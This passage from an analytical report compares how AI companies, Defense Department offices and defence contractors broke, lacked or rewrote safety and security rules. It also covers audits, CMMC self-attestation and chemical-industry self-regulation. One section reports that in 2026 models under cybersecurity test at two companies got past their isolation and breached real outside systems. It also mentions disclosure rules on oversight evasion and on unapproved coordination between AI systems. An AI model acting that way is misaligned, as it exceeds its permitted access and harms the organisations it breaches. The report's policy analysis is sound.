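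Anthropic's main reason was that a lone pause would do no good. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The new policy has a fuller version of the argument. If careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate". It had pushed for laws that would bind its competitors too, and by 2026 it saw little prospect of them. (Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, gave a further reason, the pressure that it put on staff to find that models were below its thresholds.)

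Futurism called this a spurious justification, arguing that political climates change and that a company that cannot control its rivals can still set an example. Gallagher points out that outsiders had seen the change coming. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so the problem it described in 2026 was not entirely new. By its own account, it had become less hopeful that regulation would solve the problem.

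Futurism also pointed out that on the day of the announcement, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive and threatened to cut the company off unless it loosened its safeguards for military users, which put a $200 million contract at risk. But that dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, not the pledge to pause, so the timing is weak evidence that Anthropic gave way. Kaplan denied that the new policy was any kind of U-turn.

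Anthropic may well be right that a lone pause would achieve little. That is an argument about whether the old rule was a good one. The diagnosis depends on something else, namely what Anthropic did with a rule it no longer wanted, and the answer is that it rewrote it. (The company had also written a separate, thinner document to satisfy California's law.)

A framework can deal with reckless competitors without dropping the rule. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI makes all these judgments itself, so the conditions are weaker than they look. But an outsider could still check whether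 OpenAI had made the required announcement, which would not be possible if the rule had been removed altogether.

Anthropic's revised policy lets it continue without adequate safeguards if a competitor is close. This arguably conflicts with its Seoul promise to hold back any model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. Anthropic could answer that it published its reasons for the change, as the Seoul text requires. The conflict remains theoretical until Anthropic trains or releases a model that the old policy would have stopped.

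### The testing accidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into real computer systems. Hürriyet Daily News reported that OpenAI's models got past restrictions on internet access during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models breached three organisations in tests that the company had misconfigured, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

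Both companies relied on a barrier between the test and the outside world. OpenAI's barrier existed but failed. Anthropic had set up its tests incorrectly, so its barrier was apparently not there in the form staff had assumed.

The diagnosis depends on what check of the barrier each company's rules required and who, if anyone, carried it out. In the evaluation section of its framework, OpenAI tells staff to bring out everything a model can do by using the most powerful settings and a version that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds. These instructions are sensible for measuring a dangerous ability, but they also make the test more dangerous, and the section contains no standard for isolating it. OpenAI did separately promise security controls while developing High-level models, and a strict reader could say that those controls covered the tests. A missing rule is therefore the most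 likely diagnosis for OpenAI, and the main alternative is that a rule existed but was ineffective.

OpenAI changed several rules afterwards. It tightened network access, permissions and the isolation of programs across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and began preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 framework had promised information about test results for major releases, but its transparency section did not require OpenAI to report accidents during testing. In September, OpenAI added a rule requiring it to disclose unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, whether in development, testing or use, even if they cause no harm. It published six reports at once and warned that they did not show how common such behaviour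 was.

Anthropic's immediate response was to halt external cybersecurity evaluations and pause its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post from the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A pause limits the danger while it lasts, but it doesn't determine what staff must check when the work resumes.

New rules after an accident are only weak evidence that a rule was missing before. Organisations also tighten their procedures after somebody has ignored an adequate rule, partly because a new document is easier to show to the public than a change in habits. The disclosure rule is a better example of a missing rule than most, since OpenAI's earlier text did not include one.

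OpenAI had promised to halt development at its Critical level, the one above High, until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, while it was still preparing the update, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused some internal work on Astra and its largest planned training run, which is less than a halt to development.

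OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, or that it had already specified the necessary safeguards. But in February, "cannot rule out" was enough for OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. If it had applied the same caution at the Critical level, the rule would have required the halt unless the safeguards were already specified. Whether the rule was binding in August is therefore a separate dispute from the accident itself.

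### The five diagnoses

| Case | Diagnosis | Still contested? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1 above its limit on dishonesty (August 2025) | Broken rule, which xAI removed in June 2026 | Slightly. The framework allowed for exceptions, but xAI did not invoke one |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without full misalignment safeguards (February 2026) | Disputed rule, probably broken | Yes. OpenAI says that the safeguards were due only for models with long-range autonomy |
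| Google updates Deep Think without publishing new evaluations (February 2026) | Disputed rule on running evaluations; probably a missing rule on when to publish them | Yes. It is unclear which model was running and what Google tested |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February 2026) | Rewritten rule | Not as to the rewriting, but its fit with the Seoul commitments is open to argument |
| Models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic breach outside systems (disclosed July 2026) | At OpenAI, probably a missing rule on isolating tests, or else an ineffective one; at Anthropic, undetermined | Yes. The answer depends on what each company required staff to check, and whether they did |

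## What have audits of AI in defence found?

Some questions about the company cases, such as what staff had to check before a test and whether they checked it, can't be answered without internal records. The US Defense Department's inspector general, who runs an audit and investigation office inside the department and reports independently of its managers, can get such records. Auditors from this office have walked into server rooms, watched workstations fail to lock and read access forms. Their reports on AI from 2020, 2024 and 2026 cover rules, data and security, but the auditors did not test whether any AI system behaved safely.

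### How an audit works

Government auditors build a finding from a criterion, a condition, a cause and an effect, and then make a recommendation. One example is the *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), by the Inspector General of the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War (DoW) since September 2025. The repository, known as Advana, gathers data from hundreds of the department's computer systems.

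| Part | Question | Example from Advana |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What does a written rule require? | Organisations must have a security agreement before they connect two systems |
| Condition | What did the auditors find? | 78 of 387 connected systems had no agreement |
| Cause | Why did it happen? | Officials did not think the rule covered every system, and nobody checked for an agreement before connecting one |
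| Effect | What harm could follow? | The owners of those systems might not know their duties to protect and check the data |
| Recommendation | What should managers do? | Set up the 78 missing agreements immediately |

Managers see a draft of the audit report and reply to each recommendation. If they refuse a recommendation or offer an inadequate plan, the auditors mark it unresolved. If the plan is adequate, the auditors mark the recommendation resolved, but they close it only after verifying the work.

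### Rules that nobody had written

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data and Technology* (2020) examined the department's progress in writing rules for AI and its compliance with existing security rules. It found failures in both.

The US Department of Defense set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to lead its work on AI. By March 2020, it still had no standard definition of AI, no guide to which AI information was secret and no reliable list of AI projects. It also lacked legal and privacy standards for AI and a shared store of data and tools.

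Congress had ordered the Department of Defense to define AI by August 2019. Seven months after that deadline, five parts of the department gave auditors five different definitions. The Strategic Capabilities Office defined AI as "the rapid use of broad information to inform analytic decision making", which would include ordinary spreadsheet analysis. In the Air Force, a technical manager counted a missile project as AI, while the project's own manager said it used preset flight formations and was not AI.

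Without an agreed definition, nobody could count the projects reliably. The department's cost-assessment office listed 456, including some that had ended. The auditors asked each part of the department to correct the list and arrived at 446. When they sampled the corrected list at random, they had to discard some projects that did not meet Congress's legal definition of AI.

The department had several definitions but no decision about which to use. Its chief information officer replied that a steering group had already agreed to use the one in the department's 2018 AI strategy. The auditors answered that nobody had told the rest of the department. The officer also cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which doubted that a single definition would help in such a fast-moving field. RAND may be right, but even an imperfect definition would have let the Air Force determine whether its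 missile counted as AI.

The lack of a secrecy guide caused more immediate trouble. An Army engineer told the auditors that this was his biggest governance problem, because he could not easily tell when public information used to build AI became government data that needed protection.

Staff at the center blamed a lack of authority. The deputy secretary of defense did not make its director the senior official for AI until October 2019, and the center could not coordinate AI work across the department before then. It also started with borrowed staff who stayed for six months at most, and it put hiring permanent staff ahead of writing rules. The center did work on ethics, and in February 2020 the department adopted a set of ethical principles for AI, though it had not yet agreed on a definition of AI.

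### Rules that existed but staff did not follow

The auditors also inspected security at six AI projects. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps ran one each, and contractors ran the other two, one for the Strategic Capabilities Office and one for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The auditors applied ordinary rules for computer systems, mostly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government standards body. In 2014, the department had ordered its own staff to apply NIST's controls.

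| Weakness | Where | Reasons staff gave |
|---|---|---|
| Weak passwords, or no second proof of identity at login | Marine Corps, Air Force, Threat Reduction contractor | Marine Corps: the network was offline and the team trustworthy. Air Force: the data were public. Contractor: the work was unfinished |
| No virus scans of subfolders | Strategic Capabilities contractor | The administrator was unsure whether the software could do it |
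| No scans for network vulnerabilities | Threat Reduction contractor | The company had no timetable for installing the software |
| No regular monitoring of user activity | Army, Marine Corps, Strategic Capabilities contractor | Marine Corps: no full-time administrator. Contractor: a director reviewed new employees each quarter. Army: redacted |
| Late or missing automatic lockouts | Air Force, both contractors | Air Force: the data were public. Strategic Capabilities contractor: the administrator chose 15 minutes but never checked that it worked. Threat Reduction contractor: redacted |
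| Weak physical security | Army, Marine Corps, Navy, both contractors | Marine Corps: an analyst forgot to lock up a key. Threat Reduction contractor: only authorised people could get in. Navy and Strategic Capabilities Office: the rules did not require the control. Army: redacted |

The auditors traced the weaknesses to a lack of checking. The four services had no process for monitoring whether their controls worked. The agencies that hired the contractors had not verified that the contractors met the security standard, before awarding the contract or during it. This is a problem with defence contractors generally.

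The clearest breach involved the Marine Corps key. The analyst knew that the master key to the server room belonged in a safe, but he left it on a desk, where anyone could have taken it and bypassed the card reader. Similarly, the contractor whose workstations failed to lock had chosen the right setting and would have found the fault by waiting 15 minutes.

Roughly half of the 16 weaknesses in the table are closer to disputes over the rules than to clear breaches of them. The Army, Navy and Air Force projects were not handling sensitive data at the time. An Army general wrote that the auditors had told his staff they would treat the shortcomings as suggestions until the project took in classified data. The Navy argued that the physical control was optional at its security level, and the Strategic Capabilities Office made a similar objection on its contractor's behalf. The standard for contractors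 also required an automatic lockout but did not set the number of minutes before it took effect.

All six projects had at least one weakness, but six projects out of 446 are too few to show how common such weaknesses were.

Several managers responded to the findings by citing or restating rules. The Army pointed to a regulation that already required the controls, and the Air Force promised a memorandum stressing the need to follow security guidance. Because staff had not followed the Army regulation before, the DoD Inspector General kept its recommendations to the Army open until the Army explained how it would enforce the rule.

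### The charter that came late

In early 2022 the department merged the center and three other offices into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The deputy secretary set a deadline of 1 June 2022 for a charter setting out the new office's role. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the charter was still a draft in June 2024. Officials blamed the amount of coordination the charter needed across the department and a shortage of staff to publish policies.

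The delay caused confusion. The new office and the chief information officer's staff disagreed about who was responsible for "digital infrastructure", because they understood the term differently. More than 60 official documents were still formally assigned to the four merged offices, and the draft charter and its companion instruction covered only six of them.

The evaluators also criticised the office for having only a draft plan to carry out its 2023 AI strategy. The office replied that it had emailed its guidance to data leaders, was already following it and did not need another signature. This rule was missing only if a document that people already follow needs formal approval to count as a rule. The office later supplied a finished plan, which satisfied the evaluators.

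The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has tracked the charter in updates to its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The department's office issued the charter in November 2024, the same month the evaluation came out. In August 2025 the department reorganised that office and ordered an update to the charter. A year later, officials were still coordinating the update, along with a second document on what other parts of the department must do. They expected to finish by April 2027, almost five years after the original deadline.

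### The Advana data platform

By the time of the 2026 audit, the same office had detailed security rules to follow. The DoW Inspector General tested 20 NIST controls on Advana and rated 15 effective. Ten of the 20 required written policies and procedures, and the office passed all ten. It failed five of the other ten. This looks like the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, because the office's written policies were in better order than its practices.

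Besides the 78 missing agreements, the audit found that the forms for 26 of the 29 people with privileged access, who could change how data flowed into Advana, did not justify that access. Signatures were missing from 23 forms, 14 showed contractors whose access had expired (in one case as early as May 2019), and five supported only ordinary access. Some forms had several faults. The auditors did not check whether the 14 contractors had received extensions, so some may still have needed access. Management said that the forms were four years old and that it had since automated the process.

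The office also had no general checks on whether incoming data were complete and correct, except for financial data. In the three systems that the auditors examined closely, users had built their own checks. Owners of source systems received automatic warnings of failed transfers only if they signed up for them, and the office had not told them how.

Officials said they had not thought the standard required these controls for a system as large and complicated as Advana. They also blamed staff shortages and turnover. But the department's instruction made no exception for large systems, and the office's own playbook required the agreements, so the office broke existing rules. The auditors were willing to let the office go without a control that cost too much if it documented that it accepted the risk. Like xAI with its limit on dishonesty, the office could have justified an exception in writing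 but did not.

Management said it agreed with seven of the 12 recommendations, but the auditors accepted its plans for only two. Management rejected four outright, and its answer to the remaining one is redacted. It refused to set up the 78 missing data sharing agreements (DSAs). Instead, it planned to reduce the number of agreements over two years, use them only for systems with unusual requirements, and remove "legacy references to a DSA always being required" from its procedures. This would rewrite the local rule it had broken, but the auditors pointed out that the NIST requirement would remain in place.

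Management's best argument was that NIST wrote the standard for systems in which perhaps a dozen people manage fixed connections, whereas more than 10,000 users could build connections to Advana by writing code. Management said those users and the owners of the source data should therefore check the data themselves. The auditors replied that their recommendations concerned dedicated connections between systems, which users did not control. If so, management's argument doesn't excuse the missing agreements.

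Management's refusal to warn users is harder to defend. The auditors asked for a banner saying that data might be inaccurate or incomplete. Management rejected this as outside Advana's purpose, even though it conceded that every major source system contained inaccurate or incomplete data. Still, the auditors heard of only a few cases in which senior leaders routinely used the non-financial data, so it is unclear how much harm the weaknesses did.

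An independent accounting firm tests Advana's connections to 50 financial systems every year, so the inspector general's auditors left those systems out. A clean opinion from the firm would be good evidence about those connections, but it would not contradict the auditors' findings, because it would not cover the 387 other systems or the accuracy of any AI tool that uses their data. Management cited the firm's annual testing as evidence that it reviewed privileged users, but the auditors still found faults in 26 of the 29 forms.

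### Guidance on buying AI

Parts of the US Department of Defense were already using AI in June 2023, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found no department-wide guidance on how to buy it. Because there was no departmental rule to compare against, GAO asked 13 private companies how they bought AI. Some said it was important to negotiate rights over data and intellectual property.

The gap was partly due to reorganisation. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD lacks comprehensive guidance for acquiring AI technologies, says GAO* (2023), the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had paused work on the guidance until the new office had a clearer plan. Meanwhile, some organisations within the armed services had started to issue their own guidance.

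The gap narrowed in April 2025, when the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued government-wide guidance on buying AI. It is unconfirmed whether the Defense Department has written the guide GAO recommended.

Under government-wide guidance, agencies should share what they learn from buying AI, such as which contract terms protect their rights to data. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reported that officials at the Defense Department and three civilian agencies were not ready to do this because their own policies had no rule requiring them to collect such lessons. The Defense Department agreed to change its policy.

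### Do auditors find broken rules more easily than missing ones?

Several of the main findings in these defence reports concern missing rules. Auditors need a written criterion, which suggests that they will find broken rules more easily than missing ones and so exaggerate how often people ignore rules. The findings on missing rules show that this bias is weaker than it first appears.

In most of these cases, the rule had already been ordered, so the auditors could report its absence as a failure to carry out the order. Congress had set a deadline for the definition of AI, and the deputy secretary had set one for the charter. GAO also compared the department's AI strategies with a general list of what a comprehensive strategy should contain. Interviews also helped, because the Army engineer knew which rule he needed.

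A broad standard can also expose a gap in a narrower policy. Advana's access policy closed an account after 180 days without use, or when the user or a supervisor asked. Someone who changed jobs but logged in occasionally could keep access indefinitely. The auditors rated the office as having an access policy but recommended adding regular reviews of ordinary accounts. The gap is a missing rule if judged by the office's policy alone, but non-compliance if judged by the NIST standard, which requires offices to keep track of who still needs an account.

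Auditors still overlook some missing rules. In 2020 the auditors tested passwords, locks and scans because existing standards covered them. The director of the Army's AI task force commented that AI systems have weaknesses that ordinary computer systems lack. An attacker may be able to manipulate a model's behaviour, or work backwards from the model to the data used to build it. He wanted the center to develop protections with NIST. None of the 16 weaknesses the auditors listed concerns such attacks.

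Missing rules can also hide bad conduct, because auditors cannot count breaches of rules that don't exist yet. The 2020 auditors planned to look for weaknesses in how the department governed its AI projects, but they found no framework to test against, so they assessed the department's progress in writing one. In 2024 the DoD Inspector General intended to examine how the new office bought and developed AI, but narrowed the evaluation to strategy and policy because the basic documents were unfinished. Early audits in a new field may therefore report more missing rules, and later ones more broken rules, even if staff behave the same way throughout. This makes the number of findings of each kind a poor guide to which failure is more common.

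Missing rules would probably be harder to find at an AI company than at the defence offices. Those offices answered to Congress and the deputy secretary, who had demanded particular rules in writing, while a company that writes its own framework has few such demands to meet. One is the Seoul promise to publish a framework, which let outsiders show that Mistral and Zhipu had not published theirs. But nobody had set OpenAI a deadline for writing a standard on isolating its tests, so an auditor checking OpenAI against its framework before July 2026 could easily have missed that the standard did not exist.

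## What happened when defence contractors certified their own compliance?

US defence contractors had a detailed safety standard written by somebody else, which AI companies mostly lack. Since 2016, the Defense Department has required contractors that hold certain sensitive information to apply 110 security requirements from a NIST document called SP 800-171. For years, it mostly took their word that they complied. Their record is therefore a test of self-attestation when rules exist.

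The standard protects "controlled unclassified information", which law or government policy requires people to handle carefully even though it is not secret. Engineering drawings for a weapon part are a typical example.

According to a 2023 report by the DoD Inspector General, contractors had to implement the 110 requirements "or develop a plan to implement" them, so a contractor that lacked a control but had a plan to add it had not necessarily broken the rule. Some contractors also found the text hard to follow. Jacob Horne, who works for a firm that advises defence contractors, told SC Media that the requirements had become "open-ended and nebulous". In an industry survey cited in Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check*, about 45% of respondents had not read the standard, which suggests a simpler problem.

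### How a contractor scores itself

Since late 2020, contractors have also had to have a numerical score for their compliance. According to a Pentagon statement published by OMB.report, a bidder with no current score in the department's supplier database could assess itself and submit the result to be considered for a contract.

The score starts at 110, and the contractor subtracts points for each requirement it has not met. A guide by Ancitus lists 44 requirements worth five points each, because failing to meet one could let an attacker exploit the network or steal data. Another 14, whose failure would do more confined damage, are worth three points each, and nearly all the rest are worth one. A half-finished control usually counts as missing. One exception is multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. A contractor loses five points if it has no multifactor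 authentication, but three if it has it only for remote users and those with special privileges.

Take an invented contractor, Orrin Castings, that fully meets 100 of the 110 requirements:

| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Four five-point requirements not met | 20 |
| Multifactor authentication for remote and privileged users only | 3 |
| Two three-point requirements not met | 6 |
| Three one-point requirements not met | 3 |
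| Total | 32 |

Orrin's score is 110 − 32 = 78. If it instead failed all 44 of the five-point requirements and met the other 66 (60% of the standard), it would score 110 − 220 = −110. The lowest possible score is −203, according to Secureframe's *DoD Assessment Methodology*.

Government assessors calculate the score the same way but gather better evidence. Slides by DIBCAC (2020), the department's assessment centre for contractors, describe three levels of confidence. The lowest is for the contractor's own assessment. For the middle level, officials read the contractor's security plan and question its staff, and for the highest they also go on site and watch the controls working. Orrin could report 78 in good faith and get a much lower score from officials who checked its controls on site.

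### What outside checks found

Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, and the secretary of defense asked for an audit. According to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), the auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, but only nine had contracts they could evaluate.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found that these contractors did not apply the standard consistently. *Uncontrolled Information* (2019), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists common weaknesses in using passwords and multifactor authentication, fixing known vulnerabilities, and controlling removable media such as memory sticks. Identifying these weaknesses does not require a subtle reading of the standard. The two contractors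 in the 2020 audit of AI projects had similar weaknesses.

Inside Defense reported that the armed services and defence agencies had no process to verify whether contractors used the required controls. In a follow-on audit in 2022, the DoD Inspector General found five contractors that did not use automated controls to restrict removable media, and one that had no incident response plan. The auditors again traced the problems to contracting officers who had not verified compliance. A 2020 rule required those officers to start checking, but it applied only to new or modified contracts.

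Nine contractors are too few to show how common the failures were. There is broader evidence of failure, but it is less solid. README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push* reported that DIBCAC's figures suggested most contractors could not pass a rigorous assessment. *Reality Check* describes assessments of contractors who knew about the rule and wanted to comply, none of whom met every requirement.

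These checks show that contractors often failed to meet the standard, but not how many had lied about it. The 2019 audit took place before contractors had to submit scores, and some of the firms that fell short may have had plans to improve. One court case came close to a direct test of self-attestation, which would compare a contractor's own score with an outsider's score for the same systems.

### MORSECORP and the False Claims Act

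MORSECORP, a contractor for the Army and the Air Force, assessed its own compliance and submitted the score to the supplier database. A third-party assessment later gave it a lower score, but the company did not promptly correct the one the government could see. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims about its compliance. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes this as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score after an outside assessment.

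The government brought the case under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. If a contract makes payment conditional on security and the contractor bills knowing that it has not met that condition, the government can treat the invoice as a false claim, even if the contractor delivered the goods. MORSECORP's payments were partly conditional on security, according to *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025). The settlement covered claims for payment from January 2018 to February 2023.

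The Act also pays people to report fraud. A private citizen can file a sealed lawsuit on the government's behalf and receive 15% to 30% of any money the government recovers, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, which represented the whistleblower in this case. The whistleblower, MORSECORP's head of security, sued in January 2023. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement* reports that his complaint alleged senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply. His share of the recovery was $851,000.

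The outside assessment found the problem, but that was not enough to correct the record, because the company controlled what happened to the result. The case depended on an employee who had inside knowledge and a financial reward for bringing it. An AI company that commissions a private audit of its framework could withhold a bad result in the same way.

Contractors can be liable even if nobody has stolen any data. In November 2026, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which make aerospace equipment, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that included missing security plans and inaccurate assessments. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government did not identify a specific attack or data breach in its allegations.

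The threat is serious for a company that gets caught, but few are. The Justice Department announced a programme against cybersecurity fraud in 2021. MORSECORP's settlement was the ninth under it, and only the third to focus on NIST's controls, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). The Defense Department has about 200,000 contractors and expected about 37% of them to have to meet the 110 requirements, so there were three such settlements in under four years among some 74,000 companies.

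### Adding an outside check

The department responded to the 2019 audit by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. The programme was mainly meant to confirm that contractors were following rules they already had. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels:

| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
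| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years if the information is defence-related; otherwise the contractor |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 more | DIBCAC, every three years |

At every level, the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) gives the department's forecast that 35% of all contractors would need an outside assessment at Level 2 and only 2% could assess themselves at that level. CMMC also tightened the old allowance for plans to fix gaps later. A contractor can still pass Level 2 conditionally with some gaps, but it must close them within 180 days.

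The department planned four phases. Self-assessments began on 10 November 2025, and outside certification at Level 2 was due to follow a year later. Level 3 would start in November 2027 and the full programme in November 2028.

On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the second phase before it began and set up a task force to review the programme. According to the DoD CIO's *About CMMC*, self-assessments and "select government-led assessments" would continue, and contractors still had to protect the information. Under a memo of 3 September, contracting officers had to remove outside assessments from existing contracts as well as open tenders. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, but the suspension was still in place when Congress held a hearing on 18 November.

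Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements. But the department rewrote the rule that would have made an outsider check their compliance, dropping that check four months before it could become binding. Contractors now certify their own compliance again, with the False Claims Act as the main deterrent against lying.

### Was certification worth the trouble?

The department's main objection was cost. Small businesses make up about three-quarters of its contractors. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reported that the department cited Small Business Administration estimates that each certification costs a small firm $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. The head of a five-person company told Congress that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment and any repairs.

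The outside check accounts for only part of these large sums. If the two groups of firms in the estimates are comparable, a firm that assesses itself still pays about two-thirds as much. Much of that presumably goes to security that contractors have been required to have since 2016. A company that has to pay the full cost only when an assessor is coming was probably not complying before.

The better reply to the cost objection is to protect less information. Witnesses at the November hearing, covered in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, complained that the government marks sensitive data inconsistently, so companies secure whole packages of documents when only a small part is sensitive. One witness said the task force had also concluded that clearer marking had the most potential to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Clearer marking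 would not help everyone. A manufacturer pointed out that a subcontractor cannot make a component from an engineering drawing with the sensitive parts removed.

The largest AI developers could easily pay for an assessment of this kind, so cost is a much weaker objection for them. A shortage of assessors could be a bigger problem for them, since judging whether a model is dangerous is harder than checking a password policy.

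Defence contractors already faced such a shortage. LowerPlane's *CMMC 2.0* (2026), an article by a compliance company, counted fewer than 600 assessors in early 2026. If 35% of the department's 200,000 contractors needed certification every three years, each assessor would have to complete almost 40 assessments a year, even if each assessment needed only one assessor. GAO found that the department had not worked out how to handle a shortage of assessors. The department could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme. The shortage is a good reason to start more slowly or check a sample of contractors, but it does not make self-assessments more reliable.

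Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also objected that certification is only a "point in time check". A firm could indeed pass in January and switch off a control in February, but the self-assessments that she kept have the same limitation, and at Level 2 a contractor needs to repeat them only every three years. More frequent or continuous checks would address her objection, but removing outside assessors does not.

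The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms, told the department that nothing could replace third-party verification and that self-attestation had failed. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in that conclusion, although the 2019 audit supports the claim that self-attestation had failed. Outside assessors are not fully independent either, because the contractor pays them, and experiments on auditors have tested how much that matters.

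There seems to be no published evidence that certification has made contractors harder to hack. The closest is a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, an assessment firm. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 75% of respondents saw value in Level 2 certification beyond winning contracts, and 58.3% of that group, or about 44% of all respondents, cited better security. These figures reflect what respondents believed and don't count attacks or stolen files.

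The department also did not know which of NIST's controls improved security. When it suspended the second phase, it asked contractors which ones brought "tangible security uplifts", according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). It had made the controls compulsory ten years earlier. Davies also said that CMMC did not address how to make a manufacturing line resilient to attack, a gap that assessors could not fix by checking the existing 110 requirements more carefully.

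Comparing certified contractors with the rest would not yet show whether outside certification improves security. It never became a general requirement, so the firms that have it mostly got it early, and they may have had better security to begin with. Phasing in assessments at random and comparing the number of break-ins would have been a fairer test, but the department had planned to phase them in by type of contract.

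## What have compliance studies in other sectors found?

Nobody has measured whether the defence contractors that followed their security rules suffered fewer break-ins. Researchers can get closer to measuring whether compliance reduces harm in the chemical industry and surgery, because US factories report their toxic emissions and hospitals record deaths. Civilian government agencies have no comparable measure of harm from AI, but their auditors have counted how many AI uses complied with a particular rule.

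### Chemical companies that promised to pollute less

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices for areas such as pollution, emergencies and workers' health.

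The codes required members to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not set a level of pollution, and a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

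King and Lenox used the toxic-release reports that factories above a certain size have had to file since 1987. They added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of the same size in the same line of business would normally release, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure. This let them compare a maker of industrial gases with other gas plants rather than with fibre plants, which are much dirtier. The sample covered 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996.

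Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join the programme, so a simple comparison of members with non-members is unreliable. It could overstate the programme's effect if these firms still had cheap improvements to make, or understate it if their pollution was unusually hard to cut.

King and Lenox dealt with this in two ways. They first allowed for each firm's starting level of pollution, size and sector, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. They then compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any fixed differences between firms. Members still appeared to do worse, but the result was no longer statistically significant. Only the few firms that joined or left during the period could affect this estimate. King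 and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, however, non-members began improving faster, while members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have turned public attention towards the companies outside it, shielding members from scrutiny.

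Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To address the problem of who joins, they looked for something that would push a firm into Responsible Care without directly changing pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. If regulators or local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper or more useful for the whole company, so its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so a change there is more likely to come from membership than from whatever made Dow want to join. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads easily from one Dow plant to another, and they ran statistical tests for this.

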